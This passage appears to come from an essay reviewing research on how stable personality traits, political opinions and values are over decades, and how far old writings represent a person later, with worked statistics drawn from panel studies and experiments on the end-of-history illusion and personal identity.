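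Half of the students had left the study by age 40, though at 18 they had not differed significantly from those who stayed on any of the five traits. However, Berkeley graduates with a median salary of $97,000 are not typical, and a group with more illness or unemployment might have changed differently.

### Fifty years and sixty-three years

Over fifty years, people's rank order on personality traits is much less stable. Damian and colleagues studied Americans who had filled in a questionnaire at high school in 1960, at an average age of 16. The average correlation between their scores then and fifty years later was .31 after correction, which means that someone above the median at 16 had about a 60% chance of being above it at 66. Of the ten scales, impulsiveness was the least stable, at .13, and "mature personality", which includes accepting responsibility, was the most stable, at .43.

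Average scores changed substantially, with the typical scale shifting by 0.63 standard deviations in either direction. Mature personality rose by 1.64 standard deviations, sensitivity to other people by 1.12 and calmness by 1.07, while vigour did not change.

To count how many individuals had changed, Damian and colleagues divided each person's change by the amount that error alone tends to produce:

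$$\frac{\text{second score} - \text{first score}}{SD \times \sqrt{2(1 - \text{reliability})}}$$

A change counted as reliable if, divided by its standard error, it was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which measurement error alone would cause in about 5% of people. This is a strict test. Suppose the writer's conscientiousness rises from 50 to 60 on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of the change is about 6.3, so the result is 10 / 6.3, or about 1.6, and the writer counts as unchanged despite having risen by a full standard deviation. The rise would have to be more than 12 points to count.

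Even so, an average of about 40% of people had changed reliably on each scale. The share ranged from 21% for leadership to 61% for mature personality, where nearly all the changes were increases. Almost everyone (97.9%) had changed on at least one scale and 58.9% on four or more, but only 0.2% had changed on all ten.

Their remaining measure compares the pattern of traits within a person at the two ages. If someone at 16 was more sociable than tidy and more tidy than calm, it tests whether that order still holds at 66. The average correlation between a person's two patterns was .37, not much higher than the .25 Damian and colleagues found when they paired each teenager with a random older adult from the study. Even strangers' profiles look somewhat alike, because most people rate themselves as more responsible than impulsive.

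After the researchers subtracted the average profile, leaving only what was distinctive about each person, the correlation fell to .17 (and to .01 for strangers). It ranged from −.80 to .97 from person to person, so some people had kept their own pattern almost exactly and others had nearly reversed it.

The measurements have several weaknesses. The follow-up used a shorter questionnaire than the original, and both versions reduced five possible answers to two. The reliability estimates came from only 38 people, who took the test twice in two weeks. Missing answers in 1960 may have lowered some of the first scores, which would exaggerate the rise in the averages. When the researchers adjusted for the shorter questionnaire, the rise in mature personality fell from 1.64 to 1.34 and the rise in sociability disappeared, but the average change across the ten scales stayed the same.

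A Scottish study covered an even longer period and found almost no stability. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) used teachers' ratings of 1,208 children born in 1936, each scored from 1 to 5 on six characteristics, including self-confidence, perseverance and stability of moods. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six, and each asked someone who knew them well to do so too. The highest correlation between a teacher's rating and a later one was .12, which could easily be chance. In a more complicated statistical model, the stability of moods trait did persist somewhat, at .26, but with a margin of error from .02 to .50.

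Damian and colleagues object that the study used a single question for each characteristic and a different judge each time. The results from age 77 support them. People's ratings of themselves then correlated only .26 to .48 with the ratings by those who knew them, although both described the same person at the same age. Suppose that the true stability was .31, as in the American study, and that two judges of the same person agree at about .40. The expected correlation is then

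$$0.31 \times 0.40 \approx 0.12$$

With about 170 people, the margin of error is roughly .15 in either direction, so the Scottish figures can't show that personality was any less stable than Damian and colleagues found. The teachers' ratings also partly reflected intelligence, since a child's overall score correlated with IQ at nearly .4.

Participants' age at the start of a study matters as well as the study's length. Harris and colleagues describe a study of 99 men who took a personality test in middle age and again thirty years later, at an average age of 77. The correlations between the two tests ranged from .28 to .74. Among Harvard men tested at about 22 and again at about 67, the correlations were .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness.

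### Whether people settle down

Personality might change more slowly at 50 than at 20. For years the standard evidence for this was *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, by Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), which combined 152 studies. Over intervals of 6.7 years, the average correlation between earlier and later trait scores was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years and .64 at 30, and it levelled off at about .74 between 50 and 70. On these figures, the writer's personality would still be growing more stable at 45.

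The newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change*, also found that stability rises through early life, but it found little increase after age 25. If that is right, people's rank order on personality traits should change about as much between 25 and 45 as between 45 and 65.

Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, used two national panels to compare 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans over 4, 8 and 12 years. In Australia, rank-order stability rose until midlife and fell after 50, but the German results were more mixed. Changes in health accounted for the fall in old age. People who become seriously ill are also likely to stop answering questionnaires, so a study that ignores dropouts can miss the decline.

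These figures are averages, and some people are steadier than others, so the average correlation probably understates how much of their personality steady people keep and overstates it for more changeable people. How consistent a person's profile is from one test to the next also appears to be a lasting characteristic. For many people consistency grows with time, apparently because they choose and shape surroundings that suit them, and those surroundings then reinforce their existing traits. Random events seem to have little lasting effect on most people's profiles.

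### Whether people become more mature

According to *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), which combined 92 samples, people become more self-assured, conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. Sociability and openness rise in adolescence and fall in old age. Emotional stability also rose in the newer meta-analysis, more than any other trait.

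The largest recent analysis is *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, by Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026). It combines eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with a total of 166,971 people. Some panels span more than twenty years, including Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), from 1995 to 2017, and the Wisconsin panel, from 1992 to 2024. The analysis estimates the average level of each trait at every age and aims to separate the effects of ageing from those of birth year and survey year.

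| Trait | Net change from 15 to 90 | Total movement, up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |

Both columns are in standard deviations. They differ because rises at some ages cancel falls at others, so the average can be similar at 15 and 90 even if it changes considerably in between. Conscientiousness rose twice as much among the Berkeley students over 22 years as it does here over 75. Life satisfaction had a net change of −0.51, within the range of the five traits, although most people would expect it to vary more than personality. No participant was followed from 15 to 90, so the curves combine data from different people at different stages of life.

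Not everyone accepts that people mature. Schimmack (2019), in *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years*, examined the German panel in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017 and found no steady trend in any trait. Conscientiousness was 0.26 standard deviations lower at the end than at the start. This is a good reason not to treat maturation as a law, but the sample included adults of all ages, so the average could hide gains in conscientiousness among the young and losses among the old.

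Most of the long studies also draw on a narrow range of people. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and tested them up to six times. Participants' rank order on each trait was about as stable as in other studies, with correlations from .66 to .80, but the average level of all five traits fell slightly. So rank-order stability seems to generalise better than the direction of change.

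Some of the rise in conscientiousness may be a change in how people rate themselves. People may describe themselves more favourably as they get older, and age differences tend to be smaller when somebody else does the rating.

### How much of the change is error

Schimmack thinks psychologists have exaggerated how much personality changes because they often report correlations without correcting for measurement error. Roberts and DelVecchio estimate that the average correlation between people's earlier and later scores is .55 over one year, .41 over twenty and .25 over forty. Both the one-year and twenty-year figures look low, since hardly anyone thinks that people's rank order on a trait changes so much in a year. If we treat .55 as roughly the highest correlation the tests could show, the twenty-year correlation becomes .41 / .55, or about .75.

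For a more careful version of this argument, Schimmack's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) uses three rounds of MIDUS, about ten years apart. Change accumulates, so without error the correlation between the first and third rounds should equal the product of the two ten-year correlations. Error lowers the twenty-year correlation once but the product twice, so comparing the two reveals how large the error is. For neuroticism the ten-year correlations were .78 and .80, and the twenty-year correlation was .72:

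$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.78 \times 0.80}{0.72} = 0.87 \qquad \text{stability} = \frac{0.72}{0.87} = 0.83$$

Across the Big Five, this correction raises the twenty-year correlations from .72–.85 to .83–.92. At .92, a person above the median on a trait would have an 87% chance of being above it twenty years later.

The method may correct too much, however. The correlations it started from already left out the errors in individual questions. It also assumes that every part of a trait can eventually change. Schimmack's own German results suggest otherwise. They divide neuroticism into a permanent part, about 67% of the differences between people, and a changing part whose correlation from one year to the next is .79. The correlation after *t* years is then

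$$0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.79^{t}$$

which gives .70 after ten years and .67 after twenty, with no error at all. If we put these numbers into the three-round method, it reports a reliability of .73 and raises the true .67 to .92. Schimmack acknowledges that three rounds are too few to test the method's assumptions.

James Conley, who in the 1980s had estimated the yearly stability of traits at .98, commented on Schimmack's article. He was pleased with the result but thought the new figures, above .99 a year, were probably too high because people had answered the same questionnaire each time. His own model assumed comparable rather than identical questions.

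Even a simple correction for measurement error depends on which measure of reliability researchers use. Instead of retesting people, they often use internal consistency, which measures how well the questions in a test agree with one another. Allik, Henry and de Vries (2026), in *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations*, discuss why a retest can give a higher figure. Questions about parties and about talking to strangers both measure extraversion, but each also measures something narrower, such as a dislike of parties. That dislike counts as noise in internal consistency, but if it lasts, it makes the person's answers more similar from test to retest.

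The choice of reliability figure can make a large difference. *The Importance of Specifying the Time Period in Repeated Measures* reports an average correlation of .86 over one week for ordinary trait questionnaires. Dividing a correlation of 0.60 by that figure gives 0.70. Dividing it instead by an internal consistency of 0.70, from a short test, would give 0.86. The chance of staying above the median would then rise from 75% to 83%, even with the same answers.

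The disagreement over a permanent part matters more as the years go by. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, used a model that separates permanent, changing and unreliable differences. They estimated that about 70% of the reliable differences were permanent. Conley's yearly figure, by contrast, implies that the correlation eventually falls towards zero:

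| Years | Conley's .98 a year | Permanent part, German figures for neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .82 | .70 |
| 20 | .67 | .67 |
| 50 | .36 | .67 |

The two figures happen to agree after twenty years but are far apart after fifty. The .31 that Damian and colleagues found after fifty years is much closer to Conley's figure, but their participants were 16 at the start and might not yet have formed a permanent adult personality.

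Between the ages of 25 and 45, a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 seems a reasonable estimate for most traits. This range covers most of the Kelly and Berkeley figures, and the lower half of the MIDUS figures before the second correction. It would give a person who starts above the median a 70% to 80% chance of still being above it later. They would typically differ from their earlier self about half as much as from a stranger, before adding any change in the average.

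### What the scores leave out

These distances apply only to traits, and a great many people could have the same five trait scores as the writer. If a questionnaire could reliably tell apart ten levels of each trait, there would be 10⁵, or 100,000, possible profiles. With about eight billion people in the world, that is an average of 80,000 people per profile, with more in the profiles near the middle, where scores are most common.

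Trait questionnaires don't cover what has happened to a person. The writer could forget everything from 2013 and still agree just as strongly with a statement about keeping things tidy. Values can also change while traits stay the same, which is why Kelly needed separate scales for values. A high score for openness doesn't show whether someone wants to abolish inheritance or defend it. The questionnaires don't capture how people express themselves either, because people answer by ticking numbers beside sentences that a psychologist wrote.

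Scores may also stay steady partly because people keep describing themselves in the same way. In MIDUS, Schimmack separated out the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself on every trait. The correlation between people's levels of this tendency twenty years apart was .68, nearly as high as the .72 for neuroticism.

Broad traits are probably among the more durable parts of a personality. *Personality Stability and Change* found that narrower traits, such as the components of extraversion, were less stable. Two people may both be as extraverted as they were twenty years ago, though one still goes to the same parties and the other has given up parties for public speaking.

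## Opinions and values over decades

Much of the writer's record consists of opinions on marriage, taxes, elections and other people's books. Trait scores reveal little about these opinions, which may also be less stable than traits, as attitudes were among Kelly's couples. Researchers have mostly followed political opinions, because national surveys have repeated the same political questions for decades. The evidence is therefore much better for party loyalty than for taste in books.

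### Three groups over thirty to fifty years

In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Many came from conservative families and grew more liberal there. He surveyed them again in the 1960s, and Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen later joined him for a third round. According to the grant summary on Grantome, they planned to telephone about 400 of the surviving women, which would extend the study to about fifty years. Most of the women kept the politics they had when they left college. Henry and Sears (2009) cite the Bennington results among the evidence that party identification (the party someone feels they belong to) is one of the most stable attitudes in long surveys. But Bennington was small and unusual, and its graduates may have stayed liberal partly because they married and befriended people who agreed with them.

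Another long study began in the 1920s, when the psychologist Lewis Terman picked out Californian schoolchildren with very high IQs. *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions* (Sears and Funk, 1999) analysed what 1,272 of them said about politics in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement.

| | Party | Liberal or conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Held the same position throughout | 59% | 42% |
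| Moved and came back | 6% | 12% |
| Ended somewhere else | 35% | 46% |

Few of those who moved switched sides. The correlation over the whole 37 years was about .65, which would give someone above the median in 1940 a 73% chance of still being above it in 1977.

The correlation between consecutive questionnaires was about 0.80. If every change had lasted, the correlation across three such steps would have been 0.80³, or about 0.51. The actual figure is higher, so some of the changes were probably temporary or were errors in filling in the form. Sears and Funk point out that the group was exceptionally intelligent and that the American party system was fairly steady for most of the period. Both might have made the answers more stable than usual.

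The political scientist M. Kent Jennings began a more representative study in the spring of 1965 with a national survey of 1,669 pupils in their last year of high school and their parents. *The Persistence of the Past* (Jennings and Stoker, 2001) follows the pupils to 1997. Of these pupils, 935 took part in all four rounds, at about 18, 26, 35 and 50. Their attitudes were much more stable between 26 and 35 than between 18 and 26. They were about as stable from 35 to 50, although that interval was six years longer.

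Jennings and Stoker also divided the group by how politically active people had been in the years after school, counting things like going to rallies, giving money and writing to officials. Between 18 and 26, the correlation for party identification was .44 among the more active and .55 among the less active. Between 26 and 35, it was .65 for both. On most other questions, the active group became steadier than the less active group. Perhaps activists met more challenges to the views they had brought from home and then settled on views of their own. An essay by a politically active student may therefore be a poor guide to that person's views at 30, though one written at 30 could still be a good guide to their views at 50.

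Other surveys support the idea that people's politics are most open to change when they are young. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 to test whether openness to change drops sharply after early adulthood and stays low, or declines gradually throughout life. Their results favoured the sharp drop.

### Answers close to random

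All this assumes that people have opinions to measure. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that a large part of the American public had no opinion on many policy questions and gave whatever answer came to mind. He used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many questions, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

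He found that a simple model was a good fit for answers to a question on whether to leave electric power and housing to private business. In the model, a minority have a fixed view and everyone else in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 20 people in 100 have a fixed view and 80 toss a coin each time they are asked. In a second interview, the 20 repeat their answers and so do about 40 of the 80, by chance. About 60% therefore seem to have kept their opinion, though two-thirds of them never had one. The correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.2, whether the interviews are two years apart or twenty.

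Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe an approach that underlies the main reply, from the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder. It treats changes in people's answers as errors around a real belief, and combines several questions on the same subject so that the errors partly cancel. Here are five invented answers by the writer about taxes and public spending, on a scale from 0 to 100:

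| Question | At 25 | At 45 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 55 | −25 |
| 2 | 45 | 70 | +25 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | +35 |
| 5 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Average | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The individual answers moved by 22 points on average, but their average hardly moved. More generally, if people's real views stay the same and the answers to one question have a correlation of *r* between two interviews, the correlation for an average of *k* similar questions is

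$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.2, averaging five questions gives 0.56 and averaging ten gives 0.71. Averaging can't create this stability from random answers, because *r* would then be 0 and so would the result.

However, the formula gives the same correlation between averages, 0.71, for Converse's mixture, in which 20% of people have a consistent outlook across all ten questions and 80% toss a coin for each one. So a stable average shows that some people have real views, but not that most do. The average also captures only a general leaning. Nobody could work out what the writer thinks about question 4 from the writer's average of about 60.

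The stability of people's opinions seems to vary by subject. Kiley and Vaisey found that Americans were fairly consistent on abortion and marijuana but gave almost unpredictable answers to questions about racial stereotypes.

A stable opinion needn't be well considered. A person might defend the same policy for twenty years out of habit. Since Converse, scholars have tended to assume that lasting opinions are rooted in deeper values. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, looked for evidence of this in two panels with over 22,000 people and found none.

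### Lasting updating or a settled baseline

Suppose someone rates their agreement with a statement as 2 out of 7 in one interview and 6 in the next. They may have changed their mind, or one of the two answers may have been a blip. Kiley and Vaisey turned these possibilities into two models. In the lasting-updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

$$\text{answer now} = \text{previous answer} + \text{new influences}$$

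In the settled-dispositions model, each answer starts from a personal baseline that people formed before the study began:

$$\text{answer now} = \text{baseline} + \text{passing influences}$$

A third interview can help to tell them apart. If the change was lasting, the best guess for the third answer is 6, and the first answer is no longer of any use. If the person has a settled baseline, both earlier answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

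$$\text{expected third answer} = a + b\,[\varphi \times \text{second} + (1-\varphi) \times \text{first}]$$

*φ* is the weight on the more recent answer. It should be 0.5 if people have settled baselines and approach 1 if they make lasting changes. *b* measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and *a* accounts for any shift that everyone makes together.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years, in overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, fixing *φ* at 0.5 gave the better model, so there was no evidence of lasting change. The other 108 showed some sign of it. But *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183 questions, which means most changes in people's answers didn't last.

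One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample had made a lasting change. This estimate is probably a little low. The other 110 went back to their first answer, so their changes must have been temporary. If people with temporary changes were equally likely to give either answer in the third interview, there were about 220 of them in total. That leaves 37 people with lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample.

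Kiley and Vaisey estimate that, on most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change of opinion in two years, and that no more than 5% did on any question. If different people changed in each two-year period, 1% would add up to 10% over twenty years, and 5% to 50%. So even a low rate could leave a fair number of people with different opinions at 45 than they had at 25.

People can fit the settled model without holding firm opinions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin each time also has a *φ* of 0.5, with a very low *b*. The method can't distinguish a real change of opinion that lasts a month from a misread question, and such errors push *φ* towards 0.5.

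Lasting changes were more common where something outside the person helped maintain them. People who start going to church make friends there, and people who change parties may have to change their registration. Party identification showed the most updating of any political question, at all ages. After age 30, there was no evidence of updating in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. On a few subjects, such as whether elderly parents should live with their children, older people updated more than younger ones, perhaps because they hadn't needed to think about these subjects when they were younger.

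### What longer panels add

Four years is a short time to look for slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits. Lersch added a model in which each person drifts along their own straight line while their answers fluctuate around it. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that this model fit best for 297 of the measures and the settled model for 112. The rest were inconclusive, and Kiley and Vaisey's lasting-updating model fit best for none. But the drift was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

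Edelmann and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask how much people change than whether they do. They analysed 609 questions from seven panels and divided the variation in the answers into three parts. Lasting differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of it, fluctuation and error for 22% to 37%, and steady change within people for 3% to 8%. Excluding fluctuation and error, steady change made up about 9% of the remaining variation on the median question and at most 26% on any question.

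These percentages understate personal change. Someone who moves steadily from 40 to 60 spends most of the time in between, so the variance of their answers is about 33. Two people who stay at 40 and 60 have a variance of 100, so the same 20-point gap counts three times as much when it is between people. A straight line also fits a sudden conversion badly, and any change before the first interview counts as a difference between people.

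Party loyalty seems to drift slowly. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* covers Donald Green and Paul Platzman's study of three American panels. They found that people rarely changed party abruptly in response to events, but projected that small shifts could become substantial over a lifetime.

Some people also hold steadier opinions than others. Edelmann and colleagues found that steady change mattered less among college graduates than among others on more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions. A study of ten years of British election surveys, described by the Migration Policy Centre, found that psychological predispositions partly explain who changes their mind.

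Values such as security, achievement and pleasure are broader than opinions on policy. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports that scholars have mostly assumed these values hold steady in adults. More recent research suggests that they change with age. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a large study in which values shifted predictably, and narrowly defined values revealed more about a person's stage of life than broad ones. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) followed 10,860 people for up to 11 years and found few differences between generations. If people of different generations change in similar ways as they age, we may be able to guess roughly how the writer's values have changed since age 25 without any recent evidence.

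### When the world changes instead

Someone can give a different answer because the subject of the question has changed. Of all the questions Kiley and Vaisey tested, confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest *φ*, at 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different government. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, with Obama in office throughout, *φ* was only 0.57. A person who trusted Bush and distrusted Obama needn't have changed any principles. Questions about whether the government spends too much have the same problem, since the answer depends on what it is spending at the time.

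A person can also keep the same opinion while society changes. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Someone who opposed such a law throughout those years started with a contested opinion and ended with one that barely distinguished them from anyone else.

Suppose the writer's support for legal marijuana is 60 out of 100 at both 25 and 45, while the national average rises from 50 to 70. If the standard deviation is 10, the writer has gone from being more supportive than 84% of people to more supportive than 16%, without changing any answers. A measure of rank would show a large change. But if everyone had moved up by 20 points, neither Kiley and Vaisey's *φ* nor a correlation would detect the shift.

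The national average can shift without individuals changing their minds, because older people die and younger people with other opinions replace them. Kiley and Vaisey think this explains most of the recent change in opinion on marijuana. But they found that many people changed their own views on gay marriage during a period when leading politicians were changing theirs.

An opinion can also become better or worse evidence of someone's other opinions. Jennings and Stoker used separate national surveys to follow people of about the same age as the class of 1965. The correlation between their party and their view of government help for minorities rose from .08 in 1972 to .22 in 1982 and .45 in 1996. A written opinion on that subject would therefore have been weak evidence of its author's party in 1972 and much stronger evidence in 1996. In the Terman group, the racial attitudes people had expressed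 in 1940 became less useful for predicting their politics up to 1960, but by 1977 they were more useful than they had been in 1940.

The same opinion can go with opposite party leanings in different generations. In 1996, liking the military went with leaning Democratic among Americans aged 74 and over, but with leaning Republican among those who came of age in the Vietnam years. Someone who reads praise of the army in an old essay needs to know when the writer was young before inferring their party.

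### Reading an essay from twenty years ago

If an essay the writer published at 25 shows which party they supported, the best guess is that they still support it. But Terman's group were already about 30 when Sears and Funk's data began, and the writer's party preference may not yet have been stable at 25. A later essay that announces a change of party should outweigh all the earlier ones, because people who switch parties tend to stay with the new one.

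On many questions about abortion, gender roles and civil liberties, a person's older answer predicts their next one nearly as well as a recent answer does. If two essays by the same writer disagree on such a question, a position between them is therefore a better guess than the later one, unless the writer explains the change. Software that ignores the essays' dates would do little harm on these questions, but it could easily get the writer's party wrong.

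A single answer to a detailed survey question, such as how much the government should spend on roads, is weak evidence even of what the person would say next month. An essay is probably better evidence, because the writer had to think of reasons and chose the subject. Writers are also more likely than most people to be educated and politically active, both of which are associated with steadier opinions. This is only a guess, though, because these researchers didn't compare survey answers with essays.

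Opinions about a particular leader, bank or newspaper go out of date with their subject. George W. Bush was president in 2006, so a reader of an American essay from that year about distrusting the White House has to work out whether the writer distrusted him or presidents in general. An essay from the same year in favour of gay marriage is probably still a good guide to its author's view, because public opinion has moved towards that position. An essay against it is a much weaker guide, because many opponents have since changed their minds.

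## How people judge change and identity: surveys and experiments

A developer could ask a 45-year-old writer what they believed at 25 and how much they expect to change by 65, instead of reading their essays from twenty years ago. People answer both questions readily, and they have opinions about when someone else has become a different person. Psychologists have collected many of these judgments and checked a few against old records.

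### Looking back and looking ahead

Most people think they have changed a lot but will now stay much as they are. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named this pattern in *The End of History Illusion*. They studied more than 19,000 people, most of them women. Nearly all the participants were recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 rated their own Big Five traits. Some then filled in the questionnaire again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected they would ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same stretch of life, such as 30 to 40. People predicted less change than the older group remembered, and the gap was about as large among older people as among younger ones. Other groups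 answered similar questions about values, such as security and pleasure, and about preferences, such as their favourite food and their best friend. The gap was roughly 0.3 standard deviations for personality, 0.9 for values and 0.4 for preferences.

One objection is that comparing different people could inflate the effect. A 40-year-old may read "conscientious" differently from a 30-year-old, or belong to a generation that had a more eventful decade. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore asked another 613 people both to recall how they had changed and to predict how they would change, and the gap remained. This addresses differences in how people read the questions, but the study still lacked a follow-up. Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the obvious test is to record people's predictions and check ten years later whether they came true.

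Quoidbach and colleagues tried to fill this gap with data from MIDUS, the American panel. Its members had taken a different personality test twice, about ten years apart. Quoidbach and colleagues used the intraclass correlation because, unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when everyone's scores shift in the same direction. As before, the square root of one minus the correlation gives the typical distance from an earlier or later self.

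| Change over ten years | Intraclass correlation | Distance, if strangers are 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in MIDUS | .52 | 0.69 |
| Remembered | .51 | 0.70 |
| Predicted | .65 | 0.59 |

The remembered change matches the measured change almost exactly, so Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people's predictions are mistaken and their memories are fairly accurate. Even so, the predicted change is about 85% as large as the measured change.

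Measurement error might account for the rest. The MIDUS members took their tests years apart, so differences in mood and careless answers made them look more changed than they were. Someone who fills in two forms at one sitting is probably in much the same mood for both. If the MIDUS test had a reliability of .80, the corrected figure would be .52 / .80 = .65, which is what people predicted. In that case, people's predictions would be about right, and they would be remembering more change than had occurred.

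Researchers have also compared MIDUS members' predictions of their future life satisfaction with what they later reported, and have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. Average satisfaction hardly changed, so the predicted changes look too large. But many individuals became more or less satisfied, and the predicted changes look too small compared with theirs.

A further objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that a person can expect to change without being able to predict how. The writer David Berreby explains it with the questions about preferences. Suppose each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each one is "the same", so a perfectly rational person predicts no changes at all. Yet that person should expect two, and the chance of at least one is

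$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

Ten years later, people would remember two changes on average, and a researcher would find an illusion even though nobody had made a mistake. Similarly, if the writer is equally likely to become shyer or more outgoing, the best forecast for that trait is no change.

Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. People again reported more change in the past than they predicted for the future. This is the researchers' best answer to Ellenberg, because nobody had to guess the direction of their future change. But a result in the supplementary material supports him. People had answered the questions about preferences on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". When the researchers used all four points instead of reducing them to "same" or "different", the effect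 shrank to about a third of its size.

In their last study, one group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but a second group would pay only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago. Jarrett objects that the second group knew how those bands had turned out, and might have disliked the later albums or already been to several concerts.

The gap between remembered and expected change also varies with culture. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants remembered more change than they expected, while Chinese participants remembered and expected about the same amount. The British also felt that their past selves were further away, and seem to have used this feeling to judge how much they had changed. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, Haas and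 Omura (2022) found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese. *Forever young* (2024) found the gap in children aged 4 to 11 when they thought about themselves, but not when they thought about other people.

Adults may underestimate change in other people as well, at least in personality. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the Big Five personality traits changed less than nearly all the others, including health and income. In panel data, the Big Five changed about as much as many of the other characteristics, and often more.

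I think the end-of-history illusion probably exists, at least in some Western countries, but is smaller than its name suggests. The writer at 45 is likely to somewhat underestimate how much they will change by 65, and so may be too confident that a replica built now would still represent them then.

### What people remember of their earlier selves

People can correctly judge how much they have changed and still misremember what they used to be like. In *The Altering of Reported Experiences*, Offer and colleagues (2000) re-interviewed 67 mentally healthy men at age 48, whom they had first interviewed at 14, and asked them to recall their teenage answers about topics such as family life, dating, religion and discipline. In general, the men's memories matched their old answers no better than chance.

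An old record can therefore be better evidence of what a person used to be like than the person's own memory. If the writer at 45 sincerely remembers having been relaxed about marriage at 25, but an essay from that year is full of anger about it, the essay is probably the better evidence. If a developer invited the writer to correct the old material, the corrections might replace the opinions the writer held at 25 with what the writer at 45 believes they were. The writer's memories still belong in the record, marked with the date the writer described them.

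The men in this study were recalling a much younger age than the writer is, and after a much longer gap, so the writer may remember more accurately. The teenagers' answers weren't necessarily true, since a 14-year-old may not tell an adult interviewer everything about dating. Like an essay, they show only what he was willing to say at the time.

### Which changes make someone a different person

*The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on whether people think someone is still the same person after changes such as memory loss. In one question, a man called Jim can't remember anything from before an accident, but otherwise thinks and acts as he always did. The experiments compared losses like this with changes in other parts of the mind. Participants thought that changes in moral traits, such as honesty and empathy, did the most to make someone a different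 person. Memory also mattered, especially memory of emotional events and of one's own life. Changes in perception mattered about as little as changes to the body.

Locke would presumably have put memory first. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) suggest that memory matters to people because it seems to make up a continuous state of consciousness and because nobody else has the same memories. Moral traits aren't unique in this way, since millions of people are honest. Losing honesty might make the writer seem like someone else, but honesty alone doesn't make a replica resemble the writer more than it resembles other honest people. To recognise a particular person, we need memories and habits that others don't share.

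Imaginary accidents may not show how people react to a real change in someone they love, so in 2015 Strohminger and Nichols studied the families of people with dementia. According to Noga Arikha's comment in the *'True self' Journal Club* (2017), relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which affects moral judgment, felt more acutely that they had lost the person's "true self" than did relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, which is better known for destroying memory. This agrees with the experiments, though the diseases differ in other ways. A husband who has become callous may also hurt his wife in ways that a forgetful one doesn't, and her sense that he is gone may partly express that hurt.

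### Change for the worse

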